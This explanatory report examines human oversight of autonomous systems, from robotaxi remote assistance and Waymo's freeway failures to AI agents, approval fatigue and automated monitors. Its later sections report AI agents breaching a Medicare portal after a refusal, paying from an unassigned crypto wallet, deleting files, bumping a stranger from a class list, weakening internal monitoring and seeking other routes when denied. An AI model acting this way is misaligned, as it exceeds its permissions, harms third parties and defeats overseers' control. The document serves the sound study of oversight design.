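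A stationary car may be safe for its passengers and still do harm by blocking a fire engine. The risk is real, since CBS News reports that Waymo's taxis shut down during a power cut in San Francisco. California's new rules require companies to answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. When officials send a message closing an area, companies have two minutes to direct their cars to leave it. A company could answer the phone in time and still be unable to move a car whose request for help is 150th in the queue.

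Hiring more assistants is an expensive way to prepare for an event that may happen once a year. A better solution would be to program the cars to treat a junction whose traffic lights are out as a place where everyone stops and takes turns, as human drivers do, so that they rarely need help. Assistants should also deal first with cars that are blocking traffic instead of taking requests in the order they arrive. Zoox, another taxi company, monitors how busy its assistants are and can put fewer cars on the road when necessary. Assessors should ask for a test in which a large part of the fleet requests help at once, because average waiting times on ordinary days will not reveal the problem.

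### What the companies withheld from Senator Markey

Much of what the public knows about remote assistance comes from an inquiry by Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts. On February 3, 2026, he sent 14 questions to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office published the findings and the companies' replies on March 31 (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

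All seven refused to disclose how often their cars receive help. Waymo argued that the number of requests is a poor measure of its software, because the car resolves the vast majority before an agent answers. That is a fair point, but Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions led to human input that changed the car's plan, and Waymo treated that as a trade secret too. The proportion is more useful because it would show how much the service depends on people.

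Outsiders cannot work out how often the cars request help from the number of agents on duty. Waymo's taxis were driving more than 4 million miles a week, or about 24,000 an hour. If each answer took a minute, 70 agents working without a pause could answer one request for every 6 miles driven. The same 70 might instead be answering one every 600 miles and spending most of the shift waiting.

The companies disclosed more about network delay, though Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.

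| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case, if given |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds |
| Waymo, agents in the United States | 150 milliseconds | |
| Nuro | 200 milliseconds | |
| Waymo, agents abroad | 250 milliseconds | |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds from the car, 80 to it | |
| Zoox | | 333 milliseconds |

Senator Edward J. Markey's office treats these differences as a serious risk and cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. The office acknowledges in its report that nobody has established what length of delay is dangerous for remote assistance. An extra tenth of a second matters little when the person takes several seconds to answer and the car keeps driving safely in the meantime.

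Markey also criticised Waymo for employing about half its agents in the Philippines, where they hold local driving licences instead of American ones. Waymo replied that it trains them in local road rules and keeps the most complex tasks for staff in the United States. The report raises the possibility that the assistant in the school bus case lacked an American licence or received old images, but contains no evidence of either. The assistant's view of the scene and knowledge about school buses probably matter more than which country issued the licence.

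Working hours received less attention. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts, while Tesla's typically spend 7.5 hours at their screens. Staff who answer occasional requests do not have to keep watch as monitors do, but 12 hours is still long for someone who must understand an unfamiliar road within seconds at the end of a night shift.

### When to bring the monitor back

When the software or operating conditions change, or the car keeps failing in the same way, the company should restore the monitor or limit the conditions in which the car operates until it has new evidence.

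A software update can introduce new faults while fixing old ones. Waymo's published results combine many versions, so they cannot show whether the latest is as safe as the average, although the company evaluates each version before release. A cautious operator would test an update in simulation and in monitored cars, then in part of the driverless fleet. The driverless trial would detect only large changes in safety. If 300 cars drove 200 miles a day for two weeks, the expected number of injury crashes would be about 0.6 at Waymo's present rate and about 3 if the update made the cars as dangerous as human drivers.

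California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires an updated safety case and at least 25,000 more test miles when a company changes the conditions on its permit, for example to operate in a new area. Those miles can reveal only common problems, such as a type of junction that the old area lacked. A change in the weather can also cause new problems, even in a familiar area. In May 2026 Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because its taxis were driving into flooded streets.

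Repeated failures of the same kind cast doubt on the safety case, though a single failure may be bad luck. Suppose a company claims that its cars enter closed freeway lanes no more than once per million miles, but they do so three times in half a million. If the claim were true, the chance of three or more entries in that distance would be only 1.4 percent. The company should stop relying on the claim at once instead of waiting for someone to be hurt.

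Events with a common cause should count once in this calculation. The three Waymo taxis that entered the same closure near Burlingame on November 5, 2026 are closer to one failure than to three. But Waymo's recall report in June had already described more than a dozen entries into closed freeway work zones, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* reports that the recalled cars were to avoid highways until they received new software, but the failure happened again after they returned to highways.

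California's Department of Motor Vehicles saw a pattern in the episodes that earlier corrections had not fixed, and the record supports that view over Waymo's description of them as "largely isolated incidents". The department also acted without waiting for an injury. Waymo's excellent crash figures would not have revealed the danger, because they leave out freeways and nobody was hurt in the recent incidents.

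Waymo had also anticipated this type of failure. Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that when the freeway service began, Waymo's staff said construction and police activity could be different on freeways and collisions there would be more severe. Hazards that a company has identified in advance are good candidates for a stopping rule, such as a limit on the number of work zones its cars may wrongly enter before the monitors return.

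#### Choosing between a monitor and narrower conditions

In November, Waymo suspended public freeway rides while it tested with specialists behind the wheel. This approach suits failures that a person watching the road can usually catch, and it lets the company gather evidence about the next version of its software.

Restoring a monitor to every taxi would have been much harder. Three thousand cars running day and night would need 9,000 people a day on eight-hour shifts, each trained and able to stay alert in a car that rarely fails. A company that has removed its monitors will usually have to narrow the operating conditions first. If a failure would leave a monitor no time to act, restoring monitors won't help, and the company has to narrow the conditions instead.

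California's rules suit this approach because the department can restrict the size of a fleet and the places, speeds and weather in which it operates. It can also withdraw permits. Cruise, once a rival to Waymo, lost its permits to carry the public and to test without a driver, according to the California State Assembly. Limited restrictions let a regulator act earlier, because it does not have to choose between closing a whole service and doing nothing.

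Waymo should judge whether its cars are ready to return to the freeways by how many lane closures they have handled rather than how many miles they have driven, because a car can drive thousands of miles without meeting a closure. If the old software failed at 1 closure in 1,000, the new version would have to handle 3,000 without a failure to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it is any better. A few weeks of trouble-free driving would not be enough, but monitored cars could meet some of those closures on the road, and simulation could supply variations.

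## Software agents that act faster than people can follow

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it act, such as running code, changing files or sending messages. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how people supervise agents built on its Claude models, uses a similar definition. Suppose someone asks an agent to pay last month's suppliers. The model selects a first step, such as opening the folder of invoices. A program carries out the step and returns the result, and the model selects the next one. This continues until the agent finishes or asks a question, or a person interrupts it.

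In early 2026 a typical run of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lasted about 45 seconds, but one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. Some companies now leave agents working overnight, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

### Four questions about each action

One agent may read a web page and empty a database within a minute, so assessors have to judge each action separately. They need to know how fast the action does harm, whether anyone can undo it, whether the agent can safely pause, and whether a person can understand the action in the time available.

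Many harmful actions take effect almost at once. A command that deletes a database may finish in under a second, so only a person who sees it before it runs can stop it in time. Prior approval therefore matters more for software agents than for cars, which cannot wait for permission each time they brake.

Whether an action can be undone often depends on earlier preparation. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an incident entry by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, says that several developers reported losing files and databases to a model from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. It describes the deletions as unauthorised. A developer who had made a backup the night before would lose a day's work in such a deletion, instead of possibly everything.

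Pausing is usually safe. An agent writing a report, for example, can stop between two sentences and resume days later. But an agent that stops halfway through moving customer records to a new database may leave some records in each place, and one that runs a live website has to keep responding to customers. The designer of such an agent has to decide in advance where it may pause and how to restore the earlier state if it stops anywhere else.

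Understanding what the agent is about to do is often the hardest condition to meet. A prompt may ask for permission to run setup.py, which looks routine, but the file could contain any instructions, so a person can read the prompt carefully and still have no basis for a decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files and finds 31 in which the approval prompt did not tell the user what the command would do to the files.

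### Reading, reversible changes and irreversible acts

The answers suggest a different human role for each kind of action.

| Kind of action | Example | Suitable human role |
|---|---|---|
| Reading what the agent has permission to read | Searching a folder of invoices | Later review of the log |
| Reversible change | Editing a document that keeps its old versions | Later review, before anyone relies on the result |
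| Reversible change whose harm builds up over minutes | Changing prices in an online shop | Live monitoring, with a limit on the size of each change |
| Irreversible or outward-facing act | Making a payment, deleting the only copy of a file, emailing a customer | Prior approval |

Live monitoring suits fairly few cases in this scheme. It suits the online shop because a wrong price can be corrected and because customers keep ordering at that price until someone notices. A person checking the orders as they arrive could stop the agent after the first few.

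An agent's actions need particular care when they affect people who never agreed to its work. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (August 2026) described an Australian man who asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a fitness class. The assistant found that the booking system let one user cancel another's place, and it took a stranger off the list. It could not put the stranger back, according to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency. If the assistant had asked before changing anyone else's booking, the man could have refused in a few seconds.

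Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic estimated that they made up 0.8 percent of nearly a million actions by agents using its models. The estimate relies on Claude's classification of those actions. The sample also contains a lot of repetitive file editing, so the share could be much higher for an agent that handles payments or customer service.

### How much one person can check

Suppose an agent takes 600 actions an hour and a person needs 20 seconds to judge each one. The person can check 3,600 ÷ 20 = 180 actions an hour, or 30 percent of them. Checking all 600 would take 3 hours and 20 minutes, so the company would need four people for one agent or would have to slow the agent to 180 actions an hour.

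If an agent takes 600 actions an hour and asks a person to judge only the 2 percent that are irreversible, the person reviews 12 an hour. At 20 seconds each, this takes 4 minutes.

The agent may lose more time than the person does. If each request waits an average of 5 minutes for an answer, and the agent can do nothing else in the meantime, it spends an hour waiting for every hour of work. If a manager gave the approver fifteen agents to fill the time, the approver would be back to judging 180 actions an hour without a break.

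#### When the sorting goes wrong

The 4-minute figure assumes that the software sorts every action correctly. In the next table, one sorter misses 10 percent of the irreversible actions and wrongly refers 5 percent of the reversible ones. A more cautious sorter misses only 1 percent but wrongly refers 20 percent.

| | Perfect sorter | Ordinary sorter | Cautious sorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests an hour | 12 | 40 | 129 |
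| Approver's time an hour | 4 minutes | 13 minutes | 43 minutes |
| Irreversible actions nobody checks in 8 hours | 0 | About 10 | About 1 |

The cautious sorter can be less safe than the ordinary one if its extra requests get the approver used to clicking "approve". Suppose, using invented rates, that the approver stops half of the harmful actions they see at 40 requests an hour, but only a tenth at 129. Out of 100 harmful irreversible actions, the ordinary sorter refers 90 and the approver stops 45. The cautious sorter refers 99 and the approver stops about 10. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes the same argument about two guards for a coding agent, one of which asks for approval 5 times and the other hundreds of times. The paper treats human attention as a limited budget, so the safest number of requests is below the maximum.

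Attackers could also exploit the limits of human review. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out or to show them a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action.

Better sorting software can reduce these errors but can't remove them, because whether a command is harmful can depend on where it is used. Uploading code to a private store is routine, but it may reveal trade secrets if the store is public. Harm can also come from a series of actions that are each acceptable. An agent might read a salary list, copy it into a spreadsheet and save it in a folder the whole company can open. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) concludes that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself. The approver would therefore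 need to see what the agent has already done and who will be able to open the file, which may take more than 20 seconds.

Refusing a request may not stop an agent either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that agents are designed to look for another route when a person denies permission. An approver who refuses to let an agent email a file may also need to forbid the agent from sharing it by any other means.

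### What people do when agents ask for approval

Anthropic's study found that as people gain experience with Claude Code, they give fewer approvals and interrupt more often. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with more than 40 percent for those who had used it for around 750 sessions. Over roughly the same range of experience, the share of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) that users interrupted rose from 5 to 9 percent. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step to watching for trouble.

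That is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence that people prevent harm. In 32 percent of interruptions, the most common case, people were correcting the agent or giving it missing technical information. In another 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. The study also cannot show how many harmful actions finished before anyone interrupted.

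Anthropic later tested approval by habit directly, in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the prompts mattered.

| | Dangerous commands stopped, out of 1,053 | Share |
|---|---|---|
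| Testers | 143 | 13.6% |
| Anthropic's automated check | 937 | 89% |
| Either of them | 943 | 89.6% |

The testers did worse as the session went on, as Mackworth's participants had with the clock. They stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early on and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Because the early rate was already so low, tiredness explains only part of the failure. Most of the testers were probably not reading the prompts closely even at the start.

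People may be more careful with their own files than these testers were with someone else's. Anthropic also sells the automated check, and ran the experiment while deciding to make it the default. Still, the difference is so large that people would have to be much more careful to close it. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the automated check missed. A person who saw only the few doubtful cases might do better, but the experiment did not test that.

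Records of real use show similar behaviour. Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans it presents before starting work. The two figures don't measure the same thing, because most individual commands are harmless and people reject plans for reasons of taste as well as safety. Even so, asking people to approve a plan seems a better use of their attention than asking them to approve each command, because a plan shows what the commands are for and they have to read only one plan rather than a series of prompts.

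Of the 290 reports about users' files, 80 involved people who had switched off approvals altogether, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. *Let the Agent Do It?* attributes some repeated approvals to fatigue and pressure to deliver work. Software that learns from past decisions which actions to allow may therefore mistake careless approvals for considered ones. The study suggests making prompts more useful by showing whether the user could recover from the action.

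### The Medicare breach

On June 19, 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent told to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, after the portal rejected its request for some of the data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what happened next, using emails and messages that the government released to parliament.

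| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent entered the portal at around 4 to 5 a.m. | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI had recorded the breach by this date, during a review of past runs | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emailed the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's security team noticed the email | 84 |
| September 15 | The team confirmed the weakness in the portal | 88 |

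The direct harm was small. The portal held aggregated statistics, OpenAI found no sign that the agent had opened patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's own systems did not detect the breach. If the agent had deleted or altered the data, nobody would have known for weeks, and older backups might have been overwritten by then.

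A person watching this run might have seen the portal refuse the request and stopped the agent before it tried something else. But OpenAI could not have arranged that for every run. Its review covered billions of runs, and spending 20 seconds on each of just one billion would occupy about 2,800 people full time for a year. Software has to select the runs that people look at, and do so soon after the event. Repeated attempts to get past a refusal would be a sensible criterion.

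The breach also shows a weakness in sorting actions by type. The agent opened some material without permission while looking up health statistics, a task that sounds like reading, the least risky type. An assessor should treat any attempt to get past an access control as an outward-facing act, even if the agent changes nothing.

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the 19 incidents OpenAI had disclosed by mid-October happened in May or June and came to light months later. In one, an agent under test found a cryptocurrency wallet that nobody had given it and made a payment from it on June 26. OpenAI discovered this in September. A rule that a person must approve payments would not have helped if it covered only the payment tools the designers had supplied.

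OpenAI has since stopped its models from reaching the live internet during training and testing. That measure would have prevented the Medicare breach even with no human monitor.

Many companies also use automated monitors, which review an agent's actions and can stop it or alert a person, who is then a receptive user. *Misalignment monitoring*, OpenAI's guide to one such tool, warns that the tool can miss issues and flag legitimate activity. In October 2026, two OpenAI agents weakened parts of the company's internal monitoring during coding tasks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. Anyone who relies on alerts should therefore store them and the log of the agent's actions where the agent has no permission to change them.

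### Watching the agent or limiting what it can do

Some researchers want people to keep watching consequential work. Mitchell and colleagues argued in 2025 that nobody should build fully autonomous agents, because risk grows with autonomy. A person may also recognise a harm that the designers never listed, such as the unfairness of taking a stranger's place in a fitness class. On this view, the approval experiment's poor results are a reason to improve the reviewer's job. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planted tests like those given to airport screeners, along with breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI. It also recommends choosing reviewers who do not benefit from the output they approve, as a programmer with a deadline that evening would.

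Others would rather limit the agent's permissions, because people can't keep up. An agent with a read-only password cannot delete the database, however fast it acts and whether or not anyone is watching. A common method is a sandbox, a closed environment where the agent can work but can't reach anything outside. But as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains, somebody has to configure each new ability the agent needs. Limits also can't stop an agent from misusing a permission it needs for its job. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within the folders they were allowed to use but did far more there than anyone had asked.

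Anthropic opposes laws that would require a person to approve every action, arguing that they would slow people down without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but its experiment and the arithmetic of 600 actions an hour support it. Neither supports dropping approval for the few actions that matter most, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act would allow either approach, since it requires oversight commensurate with the risk.

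Permission limits seem the better place to start, because they reduce the number of actions that a person has to judge. Suppose a shop uses an agent to answer complaints and issue refunds. With a limit of $50 per refund, the agent could still pay out $30,000 in an hour if it issued 600 refunds. If the shop also caps the total at $1,000 a day and sends everything beyond either limit to an employee, nobody needs to watch the agent issue the small refunds. The employee can check them the next morning, when the shop can have lost at most $1,000 on them.
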